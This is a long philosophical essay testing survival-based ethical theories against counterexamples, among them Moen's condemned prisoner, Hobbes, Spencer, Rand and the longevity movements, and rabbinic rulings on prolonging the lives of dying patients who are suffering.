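# Counterexamples to survival-based ethics: prolonged suffering and granted immortality

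## Ethical theories that put survival first, and how counterexamples test them

Survival matters in almost every ethical theory, usually as one good among several or as a condition for enjoying the others. A survival-based theory makes staying alive, or length of life, the highest good, the standard of value, or the thing people ought to increase. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes based his political philosophy on each person's drive to preserve his own life. In the nineteenth, Herbert Spencer judged conduct by how far it lengthened and enlarged life. Today, the best-known figures in the longevity movement treat defeating death as a moral cause.

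Philosophers test such theories with counterexamples, which are real or invented cases where a theory implies something that seems clearly wrong. The rule "stay alive as long as you can" rarely produces one in ordinary life, because a longer life is usually also a better one. The rule seems less plausible when extra time means only a slower death, or when life goes on for thousands of years after a person has run out of reasons to want it.

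### Four roles for survival

The claim that survival comes first can mean four things, and an objection that damages one of them may leave the others untouched.

In some ethical theories, survival is the standard for valuing everything else. Food, knowledge and honesty are good because they serve someone's life, and only to the extent that they do. The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand defended a theory of this kind, in which the standard for each person is their own life.

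Survival may instead be good in itself, so that being alive has value apart from the good and bad things a life contains. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held a narrower view: he thought experience itself has value, whatever its contents, but bare biological survival, as in a coma from which the patient never wakes, does not. A large enough evil can still outweigh something good in itself, so a person can agree with Nagel and think some lives are too painful to be worth continuing. Such a view is survival-based only if it also holds that nothing outweighs this good.

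Medical vitalism is the view that doctors must prolong human life whenever they can, whatever its condition. This duty is absolute, so a patient's pain cannot outweigh it. The sanctity-of-life doctrine is more modest, since it forbids intentionally ending an innocent life but does not require prolonging life regardless of the burdens.

A theory can also treat survival as a quantity to maximise. A health service does this if it counts every added year equally, whether the patient spends it hiking or in intensive care. Adding up years also allows comparisons between people, so giving six patients two extra years each, twelve in total, counts as better than giving one patient ten.

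### "Don't Die" and Vitalism

Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur who spends more than $2 million a year on his health, leads a movement called "Don't Die". In *Bryan Johnson* (2025), an interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, he described it as a new moral philosophy in which "existence itself is the highest virtue", above profit, status and power. Its rule has four parts: do not die yourself, do not kill others, do not destroy the planet, and bring AI to share the same aim. Johnson hopes people will encourage AI to do so by setting an example. In *Inside Bryan Johnson's quest to make 300 the new 70*, Mills (2026) reported that he believes humanity is already moving from the pursuit of money to "Don't Die".

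His argument starts from the claim that nobody wants to die right now. He told Bankless that this is the one desire every human shares. He argues that wanting to live forever is just wanting tomorrow, again and again, and that tomorrow always has something interesting in it.

Not everyone wants to go on living, since some people in great pain want to die now. Even if everyone did want to live, that need not be what anyone wants most. People who want to live also want other things enough to die for them. *Don't Die can be good but thriving is always better* (2025), an essay replying to Johnson, gives the example of a soldier who sacrifices his life to defend his country. Johnson wanted Thursday to come because he had "cool things" planned for it. This is a reason to want a life with good things in it rather than existence as such, and it no longer applies when tomorrow holds only pain.

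Johnson also argues that only the living can solve problems. When asked whether people who never died would hoard wealth and power, he replied that he would rather have that problem than be dead. He is right that people have to survive before they can do anything else, but it doesn't follow that survival is worth more than everything else. A violinist has to eat before she can play, but that doesn't mean she plays in order to eat.

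Vitalism, with a capital V, is a separate movement that shares only its name with medical vitalism. The entrepreneurs Nathan Cheng and Adam Gries launched it in 2023. In *The Vitalist Declaration* they ask supporters to affirm that life and health are good, that death is humanity's core problem and ageing its main cause, and that humanity should spend whatever it takes to be free of ageing as soon as possible. Supporters promise to work towards "unlimited healthy human lifespan" and to spread the message.

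Cheng has a standard speech for recruiting people to the cause. According to *Meet the Vitalists*, a report in MIT Technology Review, he opened one version by asking who in the audience thought "involuntary death" was good. He then argued that anyone who accepts that life has "inherent moral value" must conclude that humanity should try to "extend lifespan indefinitely".

That step moves from the claim that life is good in itself to the claim that it should be increased without limit. The conclusion needs a premise that Cheng left out, that each further year adds value and nothing else in that year can cancel it. The same inference fails for other goods. Friendship is good in itself, but it does not follow that a person should keep adding friends indefinitely.

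The word "involuntary" also limits Cheng's complaint to deaths that people do not choose, so the speech does not condemn a dying patient who refuses further treatment. Gries used broader language in the same report, calling death wrong "for all people". He may have meant only that it makes no difference whose death it is, but taken literally the phrase includes patients who want to die. Patri Friedman, a libertarian investor who shares the movement's hostility to death but does not call himself a Vitalist, made the exception for chosen deaths explicit. When the reporter asked what age he would like to reach, he found the question insane, since he could always kill himself without anyone's help. He objects to dying at a time he did not choose.

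### The survival of a person and the survival of a species

One of Johnson's interviewers was happy for humanity to go on for thousands of years but felt it was somewhat selfish to seek the same for himself. He asked whose existence was supposed to be the highest virtue, and Johnson answered that it was a combination of the individual's and humanity's. These can conflict. If a country will fall unless some of its soldiers die, a soldier should run if his own survival matters most but stay if the group's does. A theory that values both needs a rule for choosing between them, and Johnson did not offer one.

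*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) puts survival first in a list of five values for AI systems, ahead of continued existence across generations, society, education and truth. It applies these values to groups, and explicitly allows individuals to die in war to protect others, or to have no children, as long as humanity as a whole continues. Its argument is a reduction to absurdity. If people valued extinction and brought it about, nobody would be left to value anything, so they would have been "absurdly valuing not valuing".

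Wanting a world without any valuing in it is unusual, but it is hard to see why it is absurd. A person who has this wish holds it now, while she exists, and its later fulfilment does not contradict her having held it. The argument does establish that values need living beings to hold them, which is again a point about order. Hou and Green also draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued from this point that there is a duty to ensure that humankind exists, because without it morality would vanish from the universe.

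Vidal (2013) takes a much longer view in *The Beginning and the End*, a doctoral thesis on the meaning of life in the light of cosmology. Evolutionary ethics, the attempt to draw moral conclusions from evolution, makes survival the most important value. Vidal thinks this is nearly trivial until someone specifies what should survive and for how long. His answer, and his ultimate good, is that the evolutionary process should survive infinitely. The process may leave humans behind, since he sees no reason why they should remain the most advanced species, and his ultimate good extends past the end of this universe to new universes that intelligent beings might make.

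One counterexample to theories that treat the endless continuation of a species as the highest good is an imagined species that lasts forever in misery. Its members are born, suffer almost without relief, and die, always after raising enough children to replace themselves. None of their lives is worth living, meaning that none has an overall value above zero for the one who lives it. These theories imply that this species has a better history than one that flourishes for a million years and then dies out painlessly.

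Hou and Green's other four values do not prevent this verdict, at least when read as bare requirements for survival. The miserable creatures have generations, a society and schools, and what the schools teach may be true. But Hou and Green also say that the five values, read more generously, are the foundation of flourishing, and they want humanity's future to be good as well as long. They avoid the verdict by giving flourishing a value that does not come from survival.

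Vidal could instead reply that an evolutionary process that really continued forever would not be miserable, since he argues that violence falls and quality of life rises as societies develop. But if that trend reversed, his ultimate good would still be the continuation of the process, and he would face the same unwelcome conclusion. Jonas's defenders might say that a miserable species, unlike an extinct one, can at least hope to improve its lot, but in the case as described the improvement never comes.

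### How a counterexample works

The miserable species shows the four parts that every counterexample has. There is a theory (the endless continuation of a species is the highest good), a case (two species, one wretched for ever and one happy for a million years), a verdict that the theory gives about the case (the wretched species has the better history), and an intuition that the verdict is wrong. An intuition, in this sense, is a judgement about a case that a person makes directly, without working it out from a theory. The argument then runs:

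If the theory is true, the verdict is true. The verdict is false. Therefore the theory is false.

Arguing by counterexample is logically valid, and a single case is enough to refute a theory that is meant to hold without exception. The theory remains refuted however many other cases there are in which survival and happiness go together. A counterexample does not refute the weaker claim that a longer life is usually better, but that claim is not a survival-based theory.

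A defender can accept the theory's verdict on the case and reject the intuition against it, reasoning that the verdict must be true because the theory is. Johnson came close to this in his conversation with Bankless, where he raised a hard case himself. He asked his hosts to imagine an existence with "nowhere to go, nothing to do, no one to become". One said that it did not feel like existence at all, and the other compared it to jail. Johnson agreed that nothing could be more offensive to our ideas about existence, and took this as a reason to distrust the ideas. He said an open-minded person would try it for a month and see how it felt. But if the feeling at the end of the month is to settle the matter, then existence is no longer the highest value, because its worth depends on the quality of the experience.

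Revising the theory means changing what it values so that it no longer gives the unwelcome verdict. Cheng and Gries build such a revision into their declaration. Their goal is a healthy life without limit, so they are not asking for a century of agony. It is hard to know where to stop revising. If health has to accompany survival, and then freedom from despair, and then something worth doing, these additions may end up accounting for all the value. The essayist who answered Johnson with the soldier's sacrifice similarly complains that "Don't Die" can be stretched to cover the soldier, whose goals live on after him, but that an idea so broad should have a "less confusing name".

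A defender may also show that the critic has misdescribed the case, so that the theory does not imply the verdict. Perhaps creatures in constant pain would stop raising children, and the miserable species would soon be extinct. The critic can reply by stipulating that they go on raising children. This is fair, because a theory of what is good should apply to unlikely situations as well as likely ones. But each stipulation takes the case further from anything people have met, which makes their intuitions about it less reliable.

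Many of these disputes depend on how much an intuition can prove. Johnson told Bankless that moral reactions are scripts learned in childhood, which feel true only because people have known nothing else, and that they are not true in the way that physics or mathematics is. Johnson is partly right, since people have had firm intuitions in favour of slavery, and custom explains those better than moral insight does. But a learned belief can still be true, as beliefs about arithmetic are.

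The argument is also awkward for a defender of survival. Vidal reports a lesson of evolutionary ethics, that our existing values have no special validity because past evolutionary needs selected them. The wish to stay alive is the likeliest attitude to have that origin, since natural selection would have given animals a strong aversion to death whether or not a longer life was good for them. Johnson relies on this wish, which he calls the basic instinct of biology. In Cleave's *'Biohacker' Bryan Johnson* (2026), a newspaper interview, he asked: "Why do I need to defend that life is good?" He is appealing to intuition here, so he cannot consistently rule intuitions out when his critics use them.

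An intuition is therefore evidence, and it is stronger evidence when people with very different moral outlooks share it, when it survives reflection, and when nobody can explain it away as prejudice or a failure of imagination. If an intuition conflicts with a theory, a person cannot consistently keep both, so she can see what she would have to give up to keep the theory. The conflict does not by itself settle which of the two she should abandon.

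### Longer suffering and endless life

Counterexamples to survival-based theories follow two patterns. In one, the theory favours a longer life even though the extra time means suffering. The person will die whatever happens, or will live only in a condition he judges worse than being dead. A theory that maximises years favours the longer life because it contains more years, and a theory of absolute duty favours it because the duty applies regardless of pain. A theory on which life is good but can be outweighed by a great evil avoids this problem. Intuitions about these cases are fairly trustworthy, since many people have been in severe pain or have sat beside someone who was.

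In the other pattern, the theory has to rank an endless life above any good finite one. Suppose that every year of bare existence adds the same small positive value, v. Then n years add n × v, which exceeds the value of any finite life, however good, once n is large enough. If a superb 80-year life is worth 100 units a year, its total value is 8,000. An immortal life of dim, uneventful consciousness worth a hundredth of a unit a year passes that total after 800,000 years.

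A defender can block the result by letting later years count for less. If each year adds 99 per cent of what the previous year added, even an endless life is worth only 100 times its first year, and a good finite life can be worth more. But being alive is the same condition in year 5,000 as in year 5. If the later year is worth less, the reason is probably what fills it, such as boredom or repetition, in which case the value of a life depends on more than its length. The Epicureans held a similar view about pleasure. *Technology defeating death* (Chiodo, 2026) recounts that they thought the available pleasures are finite and that immortality could not increase them.

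Chiodo also separates people who want to lengthen life, especially healthy life, from those who want immortality. Someone who hopes for thirty more good years need not assume that every added year is an improvement, but Cheng must assume this to get from the goodness of life to a lifespan without limit. Intuitions are weaker evidence in this second pattern, because nobody has lived for a thousand years, let alone forever, and a person who feels sure that such a life would be dreadful or wonderful is guessing from a life of about eighty years.

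## A condemned prisoner who can choose a slower, more painful death

In *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (2012), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen describes a prisoner due to be executed by a government at noon tomorrow. The prisoner can choose a lethal injection, which will kill him in ten minutes, or crucifixion, which will kill him in two days. Moen thought it was clear that the prisoner should choose the injection, because crucifixion hurts so much more.

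If longer survival is always better for the person who survives, the prisoner should choose the cross, because he would live for two days instead of ten minutes and his pain doesn't count. On this view, he should choose the cross even if it gave him only one minute more than the injection.

A defender of survival might object that two days on the cross leave time for a pardon, or for the prisoner's daughter to reach him. The critic can stipulate that no pardon will come and that nobody will visit. In any case, a man who chose the cross to see his daughter would want the extra time for the visit rather than for survival itself, and he would take the injection if she were already in the room.

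The defender could also try to explain the intuition away by arguing that animals evolved to dread pain because it signals damage, and that a man who will die anyway has no use for the signal. But pain hurts just as much when there is nothing left to protect. Moen notes that a patient would pay for an anaesthetic even if the operation would go equally well without it.

Moen also describes a more ordinary case, in which a disease will kill you in two years but cause no pain until the last few days. A medicine would give you two or three more months, but it costs three quarters of your salary and makes you constantly nauseous. Moen thinks that if the poverty and nausea are bad enough, you should refuse it and enjoy two comfortable years. A theory that always prefers the longer life implies that you should buy it, however sick it makes you.

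The intuition is weaker here, since some people would put up with a good deal of nausea for three more months. But this case rules out a reply that has some appeal in the prisoner's case, namely that a man dying in agony is not really living, so his two days should not count as survival. Someone who is poor and queasy is living in every ordinary sense, since she can think, work and see her friends. The medicine also worsens the two years she would have lived anyway, so a theory cannot deal with the case just by ignoring the extra months.

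### Hobbes on death as the chief evil

Hobbes's best-known claims seem to imply that the prisoner should choose the cross. In *De Cive* (1642) he called death the chief natural evil and said that people shun it by a natural impulse, as a stone moves downward. In *Leviathan* (1651) his law of nature forbids a man to do anything that destroys his life, or to neglect whatever he thinks will best preserve it. A prisoner who chose to die in ten minutes rather than two days would seem to break that law.

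Yet in chapter 11 of *De Homine* (1658), Hobbes conceded that the pains of life can be so great that, unless people foresee a quick end to them, they may count death among the goods. The crucified man foresees no quick end to his pain, only death after two days on the cross. Hobbes's comparison of the impulse to avoid death with a stone's fall therefore cannot be exact, since enough pain can reverse that impulse.

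The concession fits the rest of the chapter better than it fits the slogan. Just before it, Hobbes names self-preservation as the first good. In Chadwick's (2024) translation, in *The Compatibility of Individual and Common Good in Hobbes's Philosophy*, he says this is because nature makes all people want things to go well for themselves, and for this they need life, health and some security about the future. Chadwick concludes that self-preservation, for Hobbes, means more than staying alive. That would explain why people stop wanting life when things can only go badly for them.

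Hobbes's account of why death is bad also gives the prisoner little reason to prolong his life. Geoffrey Gorham argues in *Hobbes and evil* that life is not good in itself for Hobbes. On this reading, death is an evil because it ends a person's power, which is his present means of getting some future good, and because Hobbes believed that dying was the most painful thing that could happen to anyone. A man nailed to a cross has already lost nearly all his power, and the prisoner's choice shows that some ways of dying are far more painful than others.

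In *Hobbes and the Two Faces of Ethics*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that Hobbes did have an ultimate good, which he called felicity and understood as a life that moves from one pleasure to the next, with more pleasure than pain. If Abizadeh is right, survival was never Hobbes's highest good, and it takes priority because the dead have no pleasures.

Most of Hobbes's political theory still holds despite the concession. He argued that people without a government live in constant danger of violent death and should accept a ruler to escape it. This argument depends on the fear of death being strong and widespread, and that fear remains so even if a few people in agony would rather die.

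Hobbes's claims about what nobody can rationally want are harder to defend. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Thomas Hobbes* reprints a passage of *Leviathan* in which Hobbes argues that no one can give up the right to resist an attacker who is trying to kill him, because he could not be aiming at any good to himself. But if pain can make death good for someone, then a fatally wounded soldier who begs a comrade to shoot him is aiming at a good to himself.

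In the same collection, a character in Hobbes's dialogue on the common law presumes that anyone who kills himself is out of his mind, distracted by "some inward Torment or Apprehension of somewhat worse than Death". After *De Homine*, Hobbes cannot always treat the judgement that something is worse than death as a sign of madness. He already suggests a more moderate view in the passage from *Leviathan*, where he writes that people give up rights to secure the means of "so preserving life, as not to be weary of it".

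### Spencer's length and breadth of life

Spencer could answer the charge that he cared only about length, because *The Data of Ethics* (1879) measures life by multiplying its length by its breadth, roughly the amount of vital activity in a given time. An oyster may live longer than a cuttlefish and still have less life, because it does so little. In the third chapter, *Good and Bad Conduct*, he says that evolution reaches its limit when an individual's life is greatest in both length and breadth, and that, other ends aside, people call conduct good when it furthers self-preservation.

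Multiplying the length of life by its breadth still gives the prisoner far more life on the cross than during the injection, unless suffering counts against breadth. For the injection to give him more, his vital activity on the cross would have to fall below 1/288 of its level during the injection. But a crucified man is awake, his heart pounds, and his muscles strain.

The third chapter adds the account of pleasure and pain that the measure lacks. Spencer argues that people who praise conduct for preserving life assume that life is worth having. An optimist approves of prolonging life because he thinks it contains more pleasure than pain, and a pessimist disapproves because he thinks it contains more pain. Both judge life by whether it brings "a surplus of agreeable feeling".

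According to Spencer, believers in an afterlife use the same test because they expect future pleasures to make up for present pains. Their creed may forbid them to shorten a miserable life, but he says it cannot justify lengthening one gratuitously. He makes an exception only for people who think God made human beings to suffer and enjoys watching them suffer, and he calls them devil-worshippers.

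Spencer's premise could apply to life in general or to each stretch of it. If it were enough that human life is pleasant on average, every act that prolongs a life would be good, including the prisoner's choice of the cross. But Spencer judges acts by their total effects on everyone's pleasure and pain, so he would choose the injection over two days of agony that do nobody any good.

This makes survival a means to pleasure, as Spencer himself says. He compares moralists who value conduct for its own sake to a miser who starts out wanting money for what it buys and ends up wanting only the money. The length and breadth of a life are still useful signs of how well it is going, but they no longer determine this when they conflict with pleasure.

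He was too quick to say that everyone agrees with him, since medical vitalists do not. His main argument also doesn't show that people value pleasure rather than life. He imagines that cuts and bruises feel pleasant and leave the victim better able to work and enjoy himself, and he says that nobody would then condemn assault. But those injuries would make the victim more vigorous as well as happier, so someone who valued only vigorous life would approve of them too. Moen's prisoner is a better test because he must choose between more life and less pain.

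### Rand and survival "qua man"

Moen's article is about Rand, who made each person's own life the standard of value because she thought things can be good or bad only for beings that can die. She would not have chosen the cross either. In a 1936 letter that Moen cites, she wrote that "any form of swift physical annihilation" was better than a living death.

Rand's ethical theory allows for this case by specifying the kind of survival that counts. Her standard is "man's survival *qua* man" (*qua* is Latin for "as"). She explained that this means whatever a rational being needs to survive as a rational being through a whole lifespan, not merely physical survival or survival from one moment to the next. Surviving for two days on a cross would not meet that standard.

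Moen objects that the phrase has two senses. In the descriptive sense, a human being has a certain nature and will soon die if he ignores it, for example by trying to live like a snail or a hippopotamus. In the prescriptive sense, some possible human lives are better than others, and people ought to choose the better ones. Moen says that Rand's argument from the conditions of staying alive supports only the descriptive sense, but that she uses the prescriptive one when she applies it. The crucified man is living a possible human life, though a short and terrible one, so the descriptive sense gives no reason to reject it.

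Rand also cannot simply call the longer, more painful life improper, because in her theory every value word gets its meaning from the needs of life. If "proper" means "good for staying alive", she cannot use it to show that a shorter life is better than a longer one. If it means something else, then life is not the only source of value.

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a similar objection in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, his reply to Rand's essay setting out her ethics. Her argument begins with the alternative of existing or not existing, so "life" there must mean literal survival. She then switches to a life fit for a rational being without giving a new argument for it. Giving "life" this second meaning from the start does not help, because most living things are not rational but they still live or die.

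Huemer also asks how anyone could tell which lives are fit for a rational being. If the test is something other than life, then life is not the only thing valuable for its own sake. If the test is literal survival, the phrase "fit for a rational being" adds nothing and cannot be used to explain why some kinds of physical survival are undesirable. If the test is whether the life is fit for a rational being, the definition is circular. He calls "man qua man" and "rational" fudge words because Rand can make them mean whatever her theory needs at the time.

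### Literal survival or flourishing

Rand's followers, who call her philosophy Objectivism, disagree about how to answer. Saint-André describes one dispute in *A Philosophy for Living on Earth* (1993). David Kelley, Irfan Khawaja and Eyal Mozes took survival as the standard, while Douglas Rasmussen and Douglas Den Uyl argued for flourishing, a translation of Aristotle's word for a good human life.

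Kelley accepts that the standard is literal survival and denies that Rand switched to a different one. On his view, "qua man" describes what keeps human beings alive. They survive by reason, which they can exercise well over a lifetime only if they have self-esteem, friendship and some enjoyment of art. These goods help people survive indirectly, much as a cooling system helps a car run without turning its wheels. Kelley insists that every value must improve a person's chances of survival in some way, because he thinks only the alternative of existing or not existing can keep moral judgements from being arbitrary.

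This removes the equivocation by making the argument depend on claims about what keeps people alive. Saint-André doubts these claims. He asks whether someone without friends or self-esteem would die sooner, and observes that many people who never organise their lives around rational goals live to an old age. If long life were the test, he says, philosophers should study the people who live longest and find out what they value.

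The reply is even weaker in the prisoner's case, because no gain in self-esteem will keep him alive past the second day, and he would still live longer on the cross than with the injection. Defenders of literal survival can respond that they judge actions by principles that usually keep people alive, since nobody can foresee every outcome. They also allow a patient in a permanent vegetative state to refuse life support because his survival has already become impossible, and the prisoner's survival beyond two days is equally impossible.

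But if that means the choice no longer matters, the theory gives no reason to avoid crucifixion. A defender who says two extra days are too few to count has to explain why without mentioning what those days are like. The medicine case is harder for the defender, because the medicine does keep the patient alive longer. Misery might weaken her will to live and so shorten her life, but the two or three extra months in Moen's case already account for any such effect.

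Neera Badhwar and Roderick Long, who both favour a flourishing interpretation, list the same problem among the objections to the literal survival view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand*. If happiness is only a means of staying alive, a long unhappy life is better than a somewhat shorter happy one, and just as good as a long happy one. They add that morality cannot be necessary for survival, since Stalin and Mao lived long lives.

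Rasmussen, by contrast, says that dying can be better, because a person may have no chance of living "a life proper to a human being". Rand's texts give the flourishing view some support. She describes reason, purpose and self-esteem as both the means to a person's life and the realisation of it, which suggests they are part of what a human life is for, as well as ways to prolong it.

A defender of survival-based ethics could answer Huemer by denying that the word "life" changed its meaning. Gregory Salmieri, in *"Man's Life" as the Standard of Value*, credits Aristotle with the view that life is an activity that comes in distinct forms. If so, there is no bare survival, only the life of a plant, a horse or a human being, and living as a human being means living by reason. This makes the snail irrelevant, but it leaves open how to compare one human life with another. The prisoner on the cross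 has a human mind and may still be reasoning clearly, so he may be living a human life in this sense.

Rasmussen and Den Uyl therefore need the further claim that a human life can go well or badly and that going well is what matters. They also need suffering to count against a life. If only flourishing counted, the prisoner's prospects would be close to zero either way, and he would have little reason to prefer the injection. They can say all this without contradiction, but they then face Huemer's point that the test is something other than life. They also face Kelley's complaint again, because people who agree that flourishing is the goal may disagree about what it consists of, and they can no longer settle that disagreement by finding out what keeps people alive.

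Moen tries to keep both ideas. Rand herself called happiness the purpose of ethics and life its standard, and he suggests she may have meant that people reach happiness by aiming at something else, as an archer hits the bull's-eye by aiming above it. Someone who works at staying alive and healthy, and learns to enjoy what keeps her so, will probably be happier than someone who chases pleasant feelings. But the prisoner should aim at something else, because aiming at a longer life now leads him away from happiness. On Moen's view, it is rational to go on living only if you have reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness.

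This explains both of his cases, though they do not prove that happiness is the only thing worth having for its own sake. A prisoner might choose the injection because he finds the cross degrading, or because he wants to die with a clear mind. The cases do show that staying alive is sometimes not worth what a person must endure.

### Two days of sleep

Someone who thinks survival is good in itself can accept that conclusion and say that the two days on the cross had some value, but that the pain outweighed it. Imagining those two days without the pain, and with nothing in its place, helps test whether they had any value.

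Suppose the prison also offers a drug that puts the prisoner painlessly to sleep at noon and kills him two days later without his ever waking. If survival matters for its own sake, he should prefer this drug to the injection, at least slightly, because he would live two days longer. If survival matters only for what it makes possible, he has no reason to prefer the drug, because the extra days make nothing possible for him. Anyone who thinks he should still choose it has to explain what he would gain.

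## A dying rabbi kept alive by prayer

The condemned prisoner could choose for himself, but in a case from the Talmud, the main collection of early rabbinic law and stories, other people disagree about how long a suffering man should live. The man is Rabbi Judah the Prince, who compiled the Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud, around the year 200. In the passage (Ketubot 104a, translated in Sefaria's *The Ethics of End-of-Life Care*), the sages fast and pray for him to live, and threaten to stab anyone who says he has died.

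The rabbi's maidservant goes up to the roof. Heaven and the people on earth both want him, and at first she prays for the people on earth to prevail. Then she sees how much his bowel disease hurts him and how often he has to go to the lavatory, each time taking off his phylacteries (small leather boxes of scripture worn in prayer) and putting them back on. Now she prays for heaven to prevail. The sages keep praying for him to live, so she throws a jar off the roof. The crash startles them, they stop praying for a moment, and he dies.

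The story is a hard case for Jewish law because the tradition values life so highly. The Talmud likens saving one life to saving a whole world, and a Jew must break almost any religious law to do it, except those against idolatry, forbidden sexual relations and murder. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading rabbinic authority in twentieth-century Jerusalem, wrote that the worth of life cannot be measured, and that Jews must break the Sabbath even to save a sick old man who cannot perform a single commandment and whose life is a burden to his family. If every moment of life is worth that much, the disciples were right to keep praying and the maidservant was wrong to interrupt them.

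"Infinite worth" makes better sense as a claim about priority than as arithmetic: no amount of pain, and no amount of any other good, can outweigh a moment of life. It cannot be meant as arithmetic, because if one hour of life had infinite value, two hours would have the same value, and nobody would have a reason to prefer the longer life. Steinberg (2021), in *The Halachic Basis of "The Dying Patient Law"*, lists authorities who give life this priority and therefore require doctors to prolong it in every condition, even against the patient's will. Many others call life holy but not absolute, since Jewish law accepts war and martyrdom, and they allow the relief of suffering to limit the duty to prolong life.

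### Praying for death and removing the salt

Rabbi Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century Spanish commentator known as the Ran, sided with the maidservant. He wrote that people should sometimes pray for the death of a sick person who is in great pain and cannot survive. Cherlow, Ganzel and Baruchi note in *Praying for a Terminally Ill Patient* that the Shulchan Arukh, the standard sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, omits the rule, but many later authorities adopted it.

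They also required the prayer to come from compassion for the patient, and some authorities would not let relatives say it, in case they were really praying for their own relief. Others do not allow it for patients in a vegetative state, on the grounds that these patients do not suffer. Cherlow and his co-authors recommend asking God to ease the pain without mentioning death.

A comment that Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi, added to the Shulchan Arukh largely determines what people may do, as opposed to pray for, when someone has lain on the point of death for a long time. Isserles forbids anyone to hasten the dying man's death by moving him, laying the synagogue keys under his head, or pulling away his pillow. People pulled pillows away because they believed that the feathers of certain birds kept the soul in the body. But if a woodchopper's knocking or some salt on his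 tongue is holding his soul back, Isserles allows people to stop the noise or remove the salt, since this only takes away an obstacle.

The distinction between removing the pillow and removing the salt is a fine one, since the feathers supposedly delayed death just as the salt did. Perhaps pulling out a pillow is worse because it jolts a dying man, but taking salt off his tongue means touching him too. Joshua Boaz, whose work Isserles drew on, protested repeatedly against the custom of removing the pillow and admitted that his own teachers disagreed with him.

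The Talmud has a clearer example, which Moshe Tendler, a rabbi and microbiologist, discusses in Sefaria's *Care of the Critically Ill*. The Romans burned Rabbi Hanina ben Teradyon at the stake and put wet wool on his chest to slow his death. His students urged him to breathe in the flames. He refused, because a person may not injure himself, but he let the executioner take the wool away and promised him a place in the world to come. Like Moen's prisoner, Hanina preferred the quicker death, but he would not injure himself to get it.

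### Feinstein and Waldenberg on prolonging pain

Moshe Feinstein, the most influential American authority on Jewish law in his time and Tendler's father-in-law, applied the story to hospitals. According to Washofsky's *Woodchopper Revisited*, two doctors asked him in 1982 whether they could withhold life-extending treatment. He replied that if a patient is in severe pain and medicine cannot save him, doctors should not give treatment that merely prolongs his life in that state. He first relied on the maidservant's prayer, but two years later he relied on the jar instead, because he thought people today cannot be sure enough of their prayers to take a failure to heal as permission to ask for death. He reasoned that they can still interrupt something that only keeps a sufferer alive, as she did with the jar.

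Feinstein called any deliberate hastening of death murder, and he required doctors to keep providing food, water and oxygen. If a patient would rather live in pain than die, doctors must treat him. Tendler stresses that only the patient can make this judgement. By that standard the maidservant acted too quickly, since nobody in the story asks Rabbi Judah what he wants.

Washofsky also quotes Feinstein's restriction that the permission applies only when the patient is in pain. If the patient is not in pain, Feinstein says, there is no reason to remove an obstacle to death, and people have a duty to create one. If the reason for that duty is that it benefits the patient, Feinstein would think the condemned prisoner should prefer the sleeping drug to the injection, because two painless days are worth having even if he is unconscious. Feinstein was less sure than most doctors that unconscious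 people feel nothing. Steinberg lists him among the authorities who thought that even a patient in a deep coma may be suffering.

The restriction is also evidence against a popular explanation of Feinstein's view. Jotkowitz and Gesundheit (2021), in *The Bioethics of Responsa*, suggest that the commandment is to heal, so it may no longer apply when nobody can heal the patient. That would explain how Feinstein could affirm the sanctity of life and still call quality of life the key concern for the dying. Tendler had a similar slogan, that prolonging life is a commandment and prolonging dying is not. But a dying patient without pain cannot be healed either, and Feinstein would keep her alive, so the difference is pain. Tendler still calls life infinitely valuable, but if severe pain can be a reason not to prolong it, its value does not have absolute priority.

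Eliezer Waldenberg, the rabbinic authority for Shaare Zedek Hospital in Jerusalem, sided with the disciples. *Unpacking the Iggerot* (Kurtz, 2024) sets out his reasons. He held that when scholars disagree with a servant, however righteous she is, the law should follow the scholars. A dying person may repent in his last moment and so earn a share in the world to come. The body and soul belong to God, so nobody has the right to give them up. Waldenberg also thought a patient in agony might still recover.

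Feinstein's ruling applies only when there is no hope of recovery, though doctors can be wrong about that. The argument from repentance gives the last moment enormous value, but as a means to the next world, and a saintly man who repented long ago gains little from it. God's ownership is the strongest reason because it makes staying alive a duty to someone else, which can hold even when longer life is bad for the person.

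But then the answer depends on what the owner wants, and Waldenberg did not think that God always wants life prolonged. Washofsky shows that Waldenberg compared a ventilator to the woodchopper and the salt when the machine only keeps the body alive from outside and cannot help the patient recover any vitality of his own. In Waldenberg's view, God has set a time to die, and prolonging life past it defies his will. Steinberg nonetheless counts Waldenberg among those who require treatment in every situation. The two reports are consistent if a patient whose body still sustains itself must have every treatment, however much he suffers, while a patient whom only the machine sustains has reached his time. According to Tendler, some Hasidic leaders accept no such limit and have insisted on shocking a dying patient's heart again and again, even when it beats for only a few minutes each time.

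### A ventilator on a timer

Steinberg, a doctor, faced the question when his father was dying. His father was unconscious, on a ventilator and dialysis, and a drip was keeping up his blood pressure. Auerbach told Steinberg not to interrupt the drip while any liquid remained in the bag, and not to hang another bag when it was empty. His father died about fifteen minutes after the drip ran out.

Israel's Dying Patient Law, passed in 2005, makes a similar distinction. It covers patients whom doctors expect to die within six months even with treatment, and it presumes that a patient wants to go on living. If a competent patient shows that he does not, his doctors must withhold treatment, though they should first try to persuade him to accept food, fluids and oxygen. They may not withdraw a continuous treatment, such as a ventilator, if this is liable to kill him, even if he asks them to. But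 he can decline the next session of a cyclical treatment, such as dialysis.

The law also provides a way round this, by counting a continuous treatment as cyclical if someone has arranged in advance for a device to deliver it in cycles. Waldenberg had already proposed a ventilator that a timer would switch off at intervals. The Jerusalem Post's *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested* describes a later version, modelled on the clocks that observant Jews use to control their lights on the Sabbath. It runs for 24 hours and gives a warning after 12. The patient or a representative can ask for another cycle, and if the patient is determined not to have one, the machine stops. Hospitals could not yet use the timer at the time of the report.

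With or without a timer, the patient has the same illness and the same wish, and dies when the same machine stops. A defender can say that with a timer the staff no longer kill anyone by flipping a switch, because continuing takes a new decision that nobody has to make. A critic will answer that somebody fitted the timer so that the machine could stop. Haim David Halevy, another Israeli rabbi, thought the timer was unnecessary because a ventilator was exactly like the grain of salt and people could simply remove it.

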